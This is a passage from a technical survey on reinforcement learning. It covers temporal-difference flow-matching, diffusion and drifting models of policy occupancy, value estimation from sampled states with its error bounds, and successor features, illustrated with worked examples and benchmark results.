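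TD²-CFM drops the artificial line for the bootstrapped part altogether. Its derivation applies the conservation law to the Bellman equation. Imagine two populations of moving points that start from the same noise distribution. The first travels to recorded next states, with density p^next and average velocity v^next. The second follows the target copy's flows from the possible next states, with density p^boot and average velocity v^boot. The Bellman equation asks for a mixture of the two with weights 1−γ and γ. Each population obeys the conservation law, and the law is linear in the flux, so the flux of the mixture is the weighted sum of the two fluxes. Dividing by the density of the mixture gives its velocity:

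v_t = [ (1−γ) p^next v^next + γ p^boot v^boot ] / [ (1−γ) p^next + γ p^boot ].

This is again an average weighted by density, which is exactly what a squared-error loss learns if it receives points from both populations in the right proportions. Each population can therefore supply its own velocities as targets:

(1−γ) ‖ v_t(x_t | s, a) − (s′ − x₀) ‖² + γ ‖ v_t(x̄_t | s, a) − v̄_t(x̄_t | s′, a′) ‖².

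In the first term, x_t = (1−t)x₀ + t s′. In the second, x̄_t = ψ̄_t(x₀ | s′, a′), and v̄_t is the target copy's velocity at that point. Training bootstraps both the position and the velocity, which is why the "TD" in the name is squared. The solver stops at time t instead of completing the sample.

Adding a cell 0 to the left of cell 1 shows the difference. Moving right from cell 0 leads to cell 1, so the bootstrapped examples for cell 0 come from the model's predictions for cell 1. At position 1 and t = 0.5, TD-CFM gives the network a target of 2 about 15% of the time and 4 otherwise, which it must average over many updates. TD²-CFM instead uses the velocity already learned for cell 1 as the target, which is 3.69 if that model is exact. In the coupled form, lines between paired points on a number line never cross, so only one line passes through this point and the target does not vary either.

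### Temporal-difference diffusion

Diffusion models also build samples gradually, but their training starts from a data example, adds random noise of varying strength, and teaches a network to predict that noise. Sampling starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

The direct combination with bootstrapping, TD-DD, generates a complete example from the target copy, adds noise to it again, and trains the network to predict that noise. It therefore has the same weakness as TD-CFM. TD²-DD instead stops the target copy at a randomly chosen noise level k. Let ε_k be the network's noise prediction at that level, ε̄_k the target copy's prediction, and x̄_k the partly denoised point that the target copy has reached. The loss is

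(1−γ) ‖ ε_k(x_k | s, a) − ε ‖² + γ ‖ ε_k(x̄_k | s, a) − ε̄_k(x̄_k | s′, a′) ‖²,

where x_k is the recorded next state with noise ε added at strength k. Farebrother and colleagues justify the split by proving that a mixture of two diffusion processes with the same noise strength is itself a diffusion process, with a drift that averages the two drifts by density. They credit Schramm and Boularias with a preliminary derivation of this loss in 2024. Their own models used 1,000 noise levels in training and 20 denoising steps to draw a sample.

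### Convergence and variance

With perfect fitting, the γ-contraction makes models trained with any of the three flow losses converge to the true occupancy. The contraction applies to the distribution of moving points at every flow time t as well as to the finished samples, so in the limit these intermediate distributions match those of an ordinary flow-matching model trained on real futures. It holds from the first round for TD²-CFM but only from the second for the other two, because an arbitrary starting network may not move points along the paths that their losses assume.

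Convergence in the ideal case therefore gives little reason to choose one loss over another. The difference lies in the noise of the gradients, which real training estimates from random samples. Let σ² be the total variance of such a gradient. If both methods start a round from the same model, and that model's intermediate distributions match those of straight-line paths, then

σ²(TD-CFM) = σ²(TD²-CFM) + γ² · E[ Tr Cov( ∇v_tᵀ u_t(x_t | x₁) | s, a, x_t ) ].

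The gradient ∇v_t is with respect to the network's parameters, and u_t(x_t | x₁) = (x₁ − x_t)/(1−t) is the velocity of the line through x_t towards x₁. The covariance measures how much this velocity varies across the possible destinations x₁ for a given x_t. In the example with cell 0, the velocity varies between 2 and 4, with a variance of about 0.52. The extra term cannot be negative, so TD-CFM never has the lower variance under these assumptions.

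A second theorem gives the same kind of formula for the coupled form, with the pair (x₀, x₁) in place of x₁ alone. If the paths are straight and do not cross, each point has only one possible pair, so the extra term is zero and the coupled form matches TD²-CFM.

The factor γ² appears because the extra noise affects only the bootstrapped share of the gradient. Farebrother and colleagues infer that the methods should perform similarly over short horizons and diverge as γ nears 1. However, γ² rises only from 0.64 to 0.98 as the effective horizon grows from 5 to 100, so most of the growth in the gap between the methods must have another source. One likely source is the covariance. Over a longer horizon, the agent usually spreads its time across more states, so lines through the same point lead to more varied destinations. Another is errors that accumulate across rounds of bootstrapping, which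 also worsen as γ nears 1. The theorems do not cover this effect because they describe a single gradient.

The extra variance comes from the model's samples, not the dataset, so drawing more samples for each transition would reduce it but require more computation. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* instead adds real data. It adapts the earlier update that combines a short and a long horizon, replacing the model's short jumps with later states from the same recorded trajectory. With a discount of 0.9 for the jumps and 0.99 overall, for example, the next state has a weight of 1%, the later recorded state 9.9%, and bootstrapping from that later state 89.1%. Recorded states then supply about 11% of the training signal instead of 1%. This works only for predicting the behaviour policy, and it brings back the bias of Monte Carlo samples from short trajectories,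 because each trajectory follows only one of the policies that collected the data.

### Accuracy over a hundred steps

Farebrother and colleagues tested the models in four simulated environments from the DeepMind Control Suite: a point moving through a maze (Pointmass) and three walking or running bodies (Cheetah, Quadruped and Walker). For each of 19 tasks, they trained a policy with the task's reward and then froze it. They trained the occupancy models to predict which states this policy would visit, using 10 million transitions from a different policy that explored by seeking unfamiliar states. The effective horizon was 100, and they trained each model with three random seeds.

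To obtain the true occupancy, they ran each policy for 1,000 steps from 64 starting states and drew 2,048 states from each run, with later states less likely to be drawn. They compared these with 2,048 samples from the model using value error and earth mover's distance. Value error is the squared difference between the policy's true value and the value estimated from the model's samples. Earth mover's distance (the 1-Wasserstein distance) measures how far apart the two sets of samples are. The table gives value error, with earth mover's distance in brackets. Lower is better for both, but the distances depend on each body's state variables, so they are not comparable across columns.

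| Model | Cheetah | Pointmass | Quadruped | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial network | 2,463 (24.0) | 1,257 (0.203) | 2,635 (36,772) | 3,691 (24.5) |
| Variational autoencoder | 1,284 (83.8) | 1,822 (0.410) | 1,156 (60.3) | 2,458 (111.7) |
| TD-DD | 454 (20.2) | 1,245 (0.149) | 1,491 (28.3) | 382 (20.6) |
| TD²-DD | 189 (14.1) | 11.1 (0.027) | 159 (22.6) | 39.0 (12.1) |
| TD-CFM | 229 (12.3) | 355.6 (0.062) | 525 (15.7) | 225 (13.5) |
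| Coupled TD-CFM | 141 (10.5) | 11.9 (0.022) | 155 (14.4) | 30.7 (11.9) |
| TD²-CFM | 135 (10.6) | 8.7 (0.021) | 142 (14.5) | 28.4 (11.9) |

Taking square roots puts the value errors on the same scale as the values, which cannot exceed 100 because rewards in these tasks lie between 0 and 1. On Pointmass, TD²-CFM was typically off by about 3 and TD-CFM by about 19. On Quadruped, the adversarial model was off by about 51, which makes its estimates almost useless. Its earth mover's distance there is very large because training diverged on two of the four tasks. On the other two, its distances were 18 and 19, not far from those of the flows. The variational autoencoder did not diverge like this, but its samples were far from the true states on all three bodies.

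TD²-CFM reduced the value error of TD-CFM by a factor of 41 on Pointmass, but by only 1.7 on Cheetah. The reduction varied even more between individual tasks. For Quadruped, the error fell from 523 to 13 on jumping and from 506 to 8 on standing, but only from 901 to 528 on walking, which accounts for nearly all of the remaining average error of 142. On Cheetah's backward flip, the two methods' errors were 399 and 371, a difference well within the variation between seeds. Lower gradient variance evidently removes a large source of error in many tasks, but other sources remain.

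The gap in earth mover's distance is much smaller. On Quadruped, TD-CFM's distance was 8% above TD²-CFM's, although its value error was almost four times as large. Value error depends only on mistakes that change the average reward, and it multiplies them by 100, the effective horizon, before squaring. Earth mover's distance counts mistakes in every state variable, including those that do not affect the reward, and it is usually above zero even between two sets of samples from the true occupancy.

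Farebrother and colleagues also varied the horizon on one maze task, in which the point travels in a loop. The errors of TD²-CFM and TD²-DD stayed low from an effective horizon of 5 up to 100, while those of the other models rose sharply, as expected from the variance argument. They describe the gap at 100 as nearly four orders of magnitude. Their detailed results for this task and horizon show a smaller gap, with TD-CFM's error about 390 times that of TD²-CFM and TD-DD's about 1,100 times that of TD²-DD.

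In a harder experiment, one network was trained to make predictions for a family of policies, with a code for the policy as an extra input. TD-CFM's value errors were again larger than those of TD²-CFM, by factors of 2.2 to 5. TD²-CFM's errors were higher than in the tests with one policy per model, reaching 170 on Pointmass and 155 on Walker. The policies and some of the tasks were different, so the increase is not a precise measure of how much sharing a network raises the error. On Cheetah, TD²-DD had about half the value error of TD-DD, but its earth mover's distance was 74 instead of 18 because its samples were widely scattered. Good value estimates for one reward therefore do not guarantee realistic samples, and the same model might estimate values poorly for another reward.

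The environments and the frozen policies were deterministic, so each starting state led to only one trajectory. The models had to learn how much time the policy spends in each part of that trajectory, but not how chance events can produce different trajectories from the same state. The experiment therefore did not test how accurate the models are in noisy environments.

### A test with curved paths

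The near tie between the coupled form and TD²-CFM agrees with the second variance theorem, since both used straight paths. The theorem also implies that the tie could break if the paths were curved. Farebrother and colleagues tested this by replacing the straight line with

x_t = sin(πt/2) x₁ + cos(πt/2) x₀,

which has the same endpoints but changes speed and direction along the way. In the coupled form, this curve determines the targets for the bootstrapped part, and the guarantee of zero extra variance no longer applies. In TD²-CFM, the curve affects only the recorded next states. The bootstrapped part takes its positions and velocities from the target copy's own flow, whatever shape that flow has.

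The results matched the prediction. On Pointmass, the coupled form's value error rose from 11.9 to 679, while TD²-CFM's rose from 8.7 to 9.2. On Quadruped, the coupled form's error rose from 155 to 522, while TD²-CFM's stayed at 142. Averaged over all tasks, curving the paths raised the coupled form's error by 310 and lowered TD²-CFM's by 3, although the coupled form's increase varied widely. This is stronger evidence for the explanation than the main comparison, because the theory predicted which of two equally accurate methods would fail. The results also mean that choosing TD²-CFM over the coupled form improves accuracy little with ordinary straight paths.

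### One-step samples through drifting

Even the best flow model needs several solver steps per sample. In *Occupancy Modeling via Drifting*, Uhrich, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) return to a generator that produces a state in a single pass, but they train it without a discriminator. They adapt drifting, a technique from earlier in 2026 that transports points gradually during training rather than during sampling.

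In drifting, the generator f turns noise ε into a sample x, and training computes a small displacement that would improve x. Let y⁺ be samples from the target distribution and y⁻ be other samples from the generator. A kernel k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖/κ) gives nearby points more influence, and the temperature κ determines how far that influence reaches. The displacement is V(x) = V⁺(x) − V⁻(x), with

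V⁺(x) = E[ k(x, y⁺)(y⁺ − x) ] / E[ k(x, y⁺) ]

and the same formula for V⁻ with y⁻ in place of y⁺. The first part pulls x towards nearby target samples. The second pushes it away from nearby generated samples, which keeps the generator from putting everything in one place. When the two distributions are equal, the parts cancel.

The occupancy version, TD-Drift, follows from substituting the Bellman mixture for the target distribution. An average over a mixture is the weighted sum of the averages over its components, so the attraction becomes

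V⁺(x) = [ (1−γ) E[k(x, s′)(s′ − x)] + γ E[k(x, x̄)(x̄ − x)] ] / [ (1−γ) E[k(x, s′)] + γ E[k(x, x̄)] ],

where x̄ = f̄(ε̄ | s′, a′) is a sample from the target copy at the next state and action. The repulsion V⁻ still uses samples from the current generator at (s, a). The TD-Drift loss is

‖ x − sg( x + V⁺(x) − V⁻(x) ) ‖², with x = f(ε | s, a).

The stop-gradient operator sg makes training treat the displaced point as a fixed target, so each update moves the generator's output slightly along V.

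A recorded transition contains only one next state, but the target copy can generate any number of samples. Uhrich and colleagues draw 100 per transition. In a deterministic environment, the estimate approaches the formula's value as the number of samples grows. One next state is not enough if the environment is random, because the numerator and denominator each need a separate average over all possible next states.

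The prediction and the target copy's samples must also use independent noise. Sharing noise helps the coupled flow, but it made TD-Drift unstable. Consecutive states are usually similar, so the same noise gives nearly the same output from both networks. The kernel then attracts the predicted sample mainly to its near-duplicate, and the target copy gradually absorbs the resulting bias.

The temperature κ also needs to be chosen carefully. Uhrich and colleagues scale every state variable to run from −1 to 1, which puts cells 2 and 3 of the corridor one unit apart. Suppose the generator reverses the correct proportions from cell 1, putting 0.9 on cell 2 and 0.1 on cell 3. With κ = 0.1, a sample in cell 2 is displaced only 0.0004 towards cell 3, because the kernel hardly reaches that far. With κ = 0.2, it is displaced 0.056, about 140 times as far. Training with a small κ can therefore place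 samples accurately within each region but correct the share of time spent in each region very slowly, and value estimates depend on those shares. Too large a κ would blur fine detail. Uhrich and colleagues chose among temperatures of 0.1, 0.2 and a combination of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and their best setting differed between environments.

In return for this tuning, the drifting model generates a sample in one network pass, while the flow model in Uhrich and colleagues' experiments takes ten integration steps. A single pass also makes it practical to calculate how changing the action would change the predicted states. Pretraining takes more computation, however, because each update compares generated samples with one another and with the 100 bootstrapped samples. The drifting models trained for 1.5 to 2 million updates, and the flow models for 1 million. Part of this difference comes from the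 low learning rate that Uhrich and colleagues chose to avoid divergence, so a better-tuned version might need fewer updates. They compared the two kinds of model by the rewards that the resulting policies earned, which does not show whether drifting predicts the occupancy itself as accurately as TD²-CFM.

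## Estimating values for a new reward from sampled states

Once a model has learned a policy's occupancy, valuing that policy for a new reward requires no further training. Janner and colleagues set out the calculation when they introduced generative occupancy models. To value action a in state s:

1. Sample N states x₁, …, x_N from the model at (s, a).
2. Work out the new reward of each sampled state.
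3. Average the N rewards.
4. Multiply the average by the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ).

As a formula, the estimate is

Q̂(s, a) = [ r(x₁) + … + r(x_N) ] / [ N(1−γ) ].

Suppose an exact model of "always right" in the corridor, starting from cell 1, produces 16 samples, two in cell 2 and 14 in cell 3. For the rewards (0, 1, 5), the average is 4.5 and the estimate is 45, close to the true value of 46. For the rewards (0, 4, 0), the same samples give an average of 0.5 and an estimate of 5, while the true value is 4.

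### Sampling noise

With an exact model, the estimate is correct on average, and its standard error is σ / [(1−γ)√N], where σ is the standard deviation of the reward over the occupancy. In the corridor, σ is 1.2 for both sets of rewards, so 16 samples give a standard error of 3 for each. This standard error is 7% of the value when the value is 46, and 75% when it is 4.

Longer horizons increase the standard error. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, σ is at most 0.5, so at γ = 0.99 the standard error can be as large as 50/√N. Farebrother and colleagues used 2,048 samples to measure the accuracy of their 2025 models, which gives a standard error of at most about 1.1, but only 128 to compare policies, which gives at most about 4.4. Zheng and colleagues used 16, as did Uhrich and colleagues, which gives at most 12.5.

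Squaring these limits makes them comparable with the value errors measured for TD²-CFM, which ranged from 8.7 to 142 across the four environments. Noise from using 2,048 samples adds at most 1.2, so nearly all of the measured error came from the models. Noise from using 16 samples could add as much as 156, which is more than the measured error in any environment.

Zheng and colleagues found that 16 samples worked well, although they suspect that noise in the estimates explains some of the variation between their training runs. So few samples can suffice partly because their agent trains a second network to predict the estimates instead of acting on them individually. That network combines estimates from many similar states and actions. Over 500,000 updates with 256 state-action pairs each, it learns from about two billion sampled states. This is additional training for the new reward, so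 it does not count as zero-shot evaluation.

### When the reward has to be fitted

Step 2 is exact if the reward function is available. If there are only scored examples, the rewards have to come from a fitted reward model r̂. Zheng et al. and Uhrich et al. each trained a network to predict rewards by minimising the squared error on 500,000 labelled transitions.

Let m be the true occupancy and m̂ the learned one. Even with unlimited samples, the value error can be as large as

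( E_m̂ |r̂ − r| + | E_m̂ r − E_m r | ) / (1−γ).

The first term is the reward model's error, averaged over the states that the occupancy model generates. The second is the occupancy model's error. *Dual-Frontier* (2026), an analysis of when an agent can trust a learned world model, derives a similar split for one-step models but averages the reward error over the true occupancy.

The effective horizon multiplies both terms. At γ = 0.99 the horizon is 100, so an average reward error of 0.01 can shift a value by 1. Drawing more samples does not average this error out. If the reward model overestimates every reward by the same amount, every policy's value rises equally and the ranking of policies stays the same, but errors that differ between states can change it.

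A low error on the labelled examples may also be misleading if the policy spends its time in states that are rare among them. Suppose the root-mean-square error on the labelled states is 0.01, but the occupancy model generates some kinds of state up to 100 times as often as they appear in the labelled set. The average reward error over the generated states can then reach √100 × 0.01 = 0.1, and the value error can reach 10. The labels do not bound the reward error for generated states unlike any labelled one.

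Sparse rewards make this worse. If one labelled state in a thousand has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, a reward model that always predicts 0 has a mean squared error of only 0.001, but it gives every policy an estimated value of zero.

### From occupancy error to value error

If the reward function is known exactly and N is large enough to ignore sampling noise, the remaining error is | E_m̂ r − E_m r | / (1−γ). Its maximum size depends on how abruptly the reward changes between nearby states.

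A reward has Lipschitz constant L if moving a distance d through the state space never changes it by more than L·d. To compare the two occupancies, pair each state X from the true one with a state Y from the model. The average rewards then differ by at most the average of |r(X) − r(Y)|, which is at most L times the average distance between X and Y. This holds for every way of pairing the states. The pairing with the smallest average distance defines the earth mover's distance W1, so

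value error ≤ L · W1 / (1−γ).

A reward equal to a robot's forward speed, for example, has L = 1. If W1 = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, the bound allows an error of 2. Tightening the bound requires knowing more about the reward, because a theorem by Kantorovich and Rubinstein implies that rewards with the same L can produce errors equal to the bound or arbitrarily close to it.

Farebrother and colleagues report averages of squared distances, so we take the square root before using this formula. The result is an upper limit on W1. For TD²-CFM on Pointmass, the reported 0.021 gives a W1 of at most 0.145, so the value error for a reward with L = 1 could be as high as 14.5.

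If we know only that the reward lies between 0 and r_max, we can use total variation (TV) instead. Pair the states so that X and Y are identical as often as possible. They then differ with probability TV, and when they differ, their rewards are at most r_max apart. This gives

value error ≤ TV · r_max / (1−γ).

*A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Ramadge, 2020) uses both bounds. It points out that total variation ignores distance, so two predictions that each put all their probability on one point have a total variation of 1 unless the points coincide. If an agent stands still and the model places it 0.001 away, the total-variation bound at γ = 0.99 is 100, which guarantees nothing for rewards between 0 and 1. The earth mover's bound is 0.1 for L = 1.

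Goal rewards have the opposite problem. A reward of 1 inside a region and 0 outside jumps at the boundary, so no finite L exists. If the agent stays just inside the boundary and the model places it 0.001 away, just outside, the true value is 100 and the estimate is 0, although W1 is only 0.001. Smoothing the boundary helps only if the slope is gentle. If the reward rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.01, L is 100, and a W1 of 0.02 gives an error bound of 200, twice the largest possible value.

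Error bounds for one-step models often require the value function to be Lipschitz, and *Dual-Frontier* calls this assumption indispensable when the model's error is measured by distance. Fan and Ramadge consider it unrealistic, because a small push on a robot's leg can make the robot fall and lose reward for a long time afterwards. The bound for occupancy models requires only the reward to be Lipschitz. However, the model still has to learn in training that two almost identical states can lead to very different futures.

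The worst-case value error of an occupancy model can also grow as fast with the horizon as that of a one-step model. Fan and Ramadge prove that a one-step model with an average total-variation error of ε can cause a value error of up to ε·γ·r_max/(1−γ)². The occupancy bound has only one factor of 1/(1−γ), but it multiplies the error of the finished model. Bootstrapping errors of up to ε per round may have built up to ε/(1−γ) in that model, which adds the second factor. For ε = 0.001, γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, the limits are then 9.9 for the one-step model and 10 for the occupancy model.

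### Rare rewards

Even a perfect occupancy model can give poor estimates if few samples land where the reward is. Suppose the reward is 1 in a goal region and 0 elsewhere, and the policy's occupancy of the region is 0.001. At γ = 0.99, this happens, for example, if the agent spends a single step in the region about 230 steps from now, or arrives after about 690 steps and stays. The true value is 0.001 / (1 − γ) = 0.1.

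All N samples miss the region with probability 0.999^N, which is 88% for 128 samples, and the estimate is then zero. If exactly one sample lands in the region, the estimate is 100/128 = 0.78, nearly eight times the true value. For a region with occupancy p, the standard error relative to the true value is √[(1−p)/(pN)].

| Samples | Probability of missing the region | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
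| 16 | 98% | 790% |
| 128 | 88% | 279% |
| 2,048 | 13% | 70% |
| 100,000 | practically zero | 10% |

Reducing the relative standard error to 10% therefore takes about 100,000 samples. A flow model with ten solver steps per sample would need at least a million network passes to estimate the value of one action in one state.

With 128 samples the standard error is about 0.28, which is small on a scale where values can reach 100. It becomes a problem when an agent has to choose between actions whose values are all this low. If one action gives the goal region an occupancy of 0.001 and another gives it 0.002, the second is twice as good, but with 128 samples for each, both estimates are zero 68% of the time.

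Whether a reward is rare in this sense depends on the policy as well as the task. A policy that reaches the same goal in 20 steps and stays there has an occupancy of 0.83, and 128 samples are enough to estimate its value to within about 4%. It is therefore easy to recognise a good policy from samples, but they give little indication of which poor policy is closer to succeeding. Extra training can partly make up for this. On four reaching tasks with Jaco, a simulated robot arm with sparse rewards, the agent of Zheng and colleagues earned about 70% of the maximum return with 16 samples per estimate, helped by its second network.

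Flow-matching models can estimate occupancy without drawing samples, because they can compute the probability density of any given state. Farebrother and colleagues used these densities to test their model. To estimate the occupancy of a goal region, one can spread points evenly over it, average the model's density at those points, and multiply by the region's volume. This works best when the goal fixes most of the state variables. If it fixes only the position of a hand, the region includes every possible configuration of the rest of the body, and a few points do not represent it well. Adversarial and drifting generators do not provide densities in this way.

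### Accuracy depends on the reward

A more accurate occupancy model does not always give more accurate values for a particular reward. On Quadruped, for example, TD²-DD had a larger earth mover's distance than TD-CFM but a much smaller value error. Farebrother and colleagues note that a model's errors may fall mostly on states with negligible reward.

The corridor shows how this can happen. The table compares two imperfect models of "always right" from cell 1.

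| Occupancy | Value for rewards (0, 0, 1) | Value for rewards (0, 4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| True: (0, 0.1, 0.9) | 9 | 4 |
| Model A: (0, 0.15, 0.85) | 8.5 | 6 |
| Model B: (0.1, 0, 0.9) | 9 | 0 |

Model A is closer to the truth in both total variation and earth mover's distance, at 0.05 against 0.1. But Model B gives the exact value when the reward is in cell 3, because it only confuses cells 1 and 2, which both have a reward of 0 in that case. When the reward is in cell 2, Model B misses the reward completely.

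The identity that gives a policy's value from its occupancy is exact for every bounded reward, provided the occupancy is exact. A learned model can still produce an estimate for every reward, but if the model is imperfect, the error can be as large as the total-variation bound. This happens when the reward is r_max wherever the model gives too little probability and 0 elsewhere. If a model leaves out a region with an occupancy of 0.001, hardly any test of its overall accuracy would reveal the gap, but its value estimate for a reward given only in that region would be zero however many samples one draws.

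Good estimates on one set of tasks are thus only limited evidence that estimates will be good on a task that rewards different states. The training loss doesn't resolve this uncertainty, since Farebrother and colleagues warn that bootstrapped losses are weak evidence of a model's quality. One can check an estimate directly by running the policy and comparing the rewards it collects with the estimate, but this is often impossible with only a fixed dataset.

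## Successor features and the rewards they can represent

A generative occupancy model can value a policy for any reward, but a rare reward may require a hundred thousand samples. Successor features avoid sampling by having the designer choose d properties of a state in advance, such as a robot's speed or height, and write them as a vector φ(s). The model then learns only how much of each property the agent will accumulate. Computing a value takes one dot product, but the result is exact only for rewards that are weighted sums of the chosen properties.

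### Accumulated features

The successor features of a policy π are

ψ^π(s, a) = E[ φ(S₁) + γ φ(S₂) + γ² φ(S₃) + … ] = E[φ(X)] / (1−γ), with X drawn from m^π(· | s, a).

Suppose the corridor has two features. One is 1 in cell 1 and 0 elsewhere, and the other is 1 in cell 3 and 0 elsewhere. Starting from cell 1, "always right" never returns to cell 1 and spends 9 discounted steps in cell 3, so ψ = (0, 9). If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, r(x) = φ(x)ᵀw, then the policy's value is Q = ψᵀw, with the same weights. A reward of 5 in cell 3 has weights (0, 5), so Q = 45.

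Each feature plays the part of a reward, so ψ satisfies one ordinary Bellman equation per feature:

ψ^π(s, a) = E[ φ(S′) + γ ψ^π(S′, A′) ].

A network can learn it from single recorded transitions by minimising

‖ ψ(s, a) − φ(s′) − γ ψ̄(s′, a′) ‖²,

where a′ is the policy's action in s′ and ψ̄ is the target copy. A squared-error loss learns averages, and ψ is an average, so no generative model is necessary.

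### A policy for every task vector

Successor features of one policy provide only zero-shot evaluation. Universal successor features, which Borsa and colleagues introduced in 2018, extend the idea to control. Every task vector z stands for the reward φᵀz and has its own policy,

π_z(s) = argmax_a ψ(s, a, z)ᵀz,

where ψ(s, a, z) are the successor features of π_z itself. The definition is circular, and training resolves the circle as Q-learning does. Each update draws a recorded transition and a random z, lets the current network choose the next action for that z, and applies the loss above. With continuous actions, a second network learns to output the best action. Di Ventura and colleagues call such training pseudo reward-free, because the data contain no rewards but the agent practises on invented ones.

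The vector loss teaches the network more than it needs for acting. It learns what π_z is worth for every reward φᵀz′, while the choice of action uses only z′ = z. Touati and colleagues therefore multiply the error by z before squaring it,

( ψ(s, a, z)ᵀz − φ(s′)ᵀz − γ ψ̄(s′, a′, z)ᵀz )²,

and report better performance. The saving has a cost: this loss does not train the network to value π_z for other tasks, which a method that compares several known policies on a new reward would require.

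When a new reward arrives, linear regression finds its task vector:

z_r = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[φ r],

with both averages taken over recorded states. The matrix does not depend on the reward, so one can compute it beforehand. For a single goal state, the remaining average is simply φ at the goal, up to a positive factor. That factor does not matter, because doubling a reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

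### The guarantee for linear rewards

Suppose the reward is exactly r = φᵀw and no feature is a weighted sum of the others on the data. The regression then returns z = w. Multiplying the successor features of π_w by w gives

ψ(s, a, w)ᵀw = E[ φ(S₁)ᵀw + γ φ(S₂)ᵀw + … ] = E[ r(S₁) + γ r(S₂) + … ],

which is the Q-value of π_w for the new reward. By definition, π_w chooses the action that maximises this same quantity. The policy is therefore greedy with respect to its own Q-values, so those values satisfy the Bellman equation for optimal control. That equation has only one solution, by the same contraction argument as for occupancy, so π_w is optimal.

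The best achievable values do not add up across rewards, even though the reward is linear in z, because the policy changes with z and so ψ(s, a, z) does too.

For other rewards, let ε_r be the largest gap between r and its fit φᵀz at any state, and let ε_ψ be the largest error in the learned successor features for that z. The value lost compared with the best policy is then at most

2 (ε_r + ‖z‖ ε_ψ) / (1−γ).

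The effective horizon multiplies the reward misfit, as it does for any fitted reward. The factor 2 appears because the misfit can make the best policy look worse and the chosen one look better. Di Ventura and colleagues give a bound of this form but omit the factor 2/(1−γ) from the ε_ψ term. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) includes it. The factor is needed because an agent that slightly misjudges two actions can choose the worse one at every step and lose a little each time.

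At γ = 0.99, a misfit of 0.5 makes the bound uninformative for rewards between 0 and 1, because it allows a loss of 100, the largest possible. The bound also depends on the largest misfit anywhere, whereas the regression minimises the average squared misfit on recorded states.

Adding features reduces the error in representing the reward but gives the network more to learn. Di Ventura and colleagues measured both this reward error and the error in the learned successor features in their 104-state grid, using features that each mark a block of cells. Smaller blocks eventually removed the reward error, but the successor-feature error grew, and the total stayed about the same.

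### Rewards that vanish and rewards that survive

The two features that mark the ends of the corridor cannot represent the rewards (0, 4, 0). Both features are 0 in cell 2, so with data that contain each cell equally often, E[φ r] = (0, 0) and the task vector is zero. Every action then has an estimated value of 0, so the agent may stand against a wall forever and earn nothing, while moving back and forth between cells 1 and 2 is worth about 21. The features also omit the middle entry of the rewards (0, 1, 5), but the resulting policy is still "always right", which happens to be the best one.

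Subtracting 4 from the reward in every cell turns (0, 4, 0) into (−4, 0, −4). This lowers the value of every policy by 40, so the best policy stays the same. The regression can now fit the reward exactly, with z = (−4, −4), and the agent shuttles as it should. Whether the features can represent a task thus depends on where the reward's zero point is set, which is arbitrary. In the corridor, adding a feature that equals 1 everywhere removes this dependence.

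The guarantee also says nothing against rewards that the features fit badly. Touati and colleagues give the example of n states arranged in a circle, where the agent can step left or right. Two features,

φ(s) = ( cos(2πs/n), sin(2πs/n) ),

are enough to find the best route to any state. Take n = 12, like the hours on a clock, with a reward of 1 at 12 o'clock and uniform data. The fitted reward is a smooth hill, one sixth of the cosine of the angle from 12. It is 0.17 at the goal, 0 at 3 and 9 o'clock, and −0.17 at 6. This is a poor fit, with an error of 0.83 at the goal. At γ = 0.9 the bound allows a loss of 16.7, more than any policy could earn. Yet the quickest way up the hill is also the quickest way to the goal, so the policy is optimal.

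Touati and colleagues extend the example to grids, where a sine and a cosine per dimension are enough. On a three-dimensional grid with ten positions per dimension, six features cover all 1,000 goals, whereas marking each goal separately would take 1,000 features.

The same two features fail if the clock has equal rewards at 12 and at 6. The hills for the two rewards cancel exactly, so the task vector is again zero. A second pair of features, with two hills around the circle, would solve this task. Success at reaching each state on its own therefore doesn't show that the features can handle combinations of goals.

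### Why a faithful encoding can fail

An obvious way to learn φ is to require that it keep all the information in the state. An autoencoder does this by training a decoder to rebuild s from φ(s). One-step prediction imposes a similar requirement. A forward model predicts the next state from φ(s) and the action, and an inverse model predicts the action from φ(s) and φ(s′).

In a two-dimensional maze, the coordinates (x, y) fully describe the state, so training an encoder may leave them almost unchanged. Touati and colleagues believe this is why none of the encoder-based methods they tried learned good policies in their maze. A reward that is linear in the coordinates has the form ax + by, which has no peak in the maze's interior. Maximizing it therefore sends the agent as far as possible in one direction instead of to a chosen spot.

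A network that receives the position (x, y) could easily compute the distance to a goal, but successor features with φ = (x, y) sum φ over the future before the task vector z is applied. An agent that stands in the centre of a room and one that divides its time equally between opposite corners have the same average position, so no choice of z can distinguish them. Features for control must therefore have averages that distinguish behaviours, which is a stronger requirement than having values that distinguish states.

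### Features that reflect time

Several criteria use the order in which states follow one another. Laplacian eigenfunctions, named after an operator that measures how much a function varies between neighbouring states, minimise

E ‖ φ(s) − φ(s′) ‖² + a penalty unless E[φφᵀ] is close to the identity matrix.

The squared difference makes features change slowly along recorded paths. The penalty prevents the trivial answer in which every state has the same features. On the circle, with an agent that steps left or right at random, the slowest non-constant features are the sine and cosine.

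Slow features matter because fast ones average out. On a circle of 100 states, each random step multiplies the expected value of a pattern with one hill by 0.998, and that of a pattern with ten hills by 0.809. The two factors are similar, but summed over the future at γ = 0.99, the patterns have weights of about 83 and 4. Touati and colleagues prove that features that exactly compress the one-step transition probabilities would give optimal policies for every reward. But one step hardly changes the state of a physical system, so features have similar one-step weights and no small set of them stands out.

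Contrastive learning covers longer time spans by drawing pairs of states a random number of steps apart on the same trajectory. It trains the features of each pair to match better than those of unrelated states. Touati and colleagues show that this approximately finds the main patterns in the behaviour policy's occupancy. The method requires whole trajectories, and its Monte Carlo samples have high variance, so they also derive a bootstrapped version that works with single transitions. Both versions model only the states that the behaviour policy goes on to visit.

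*Foundation Policies with Hilbert Representations* (2024) presents a method known as HILP, which instead builds a map in which distance means travel time. It trains φ so that ‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖ matches the smallest number of steps from s to g. The agent then learns a policy for each direction z on this map, with the reward

(φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz,

which pays for movement in that direction. For a new task, regression finds the direction whose reward fits best, so the method still depends on a linear fit.

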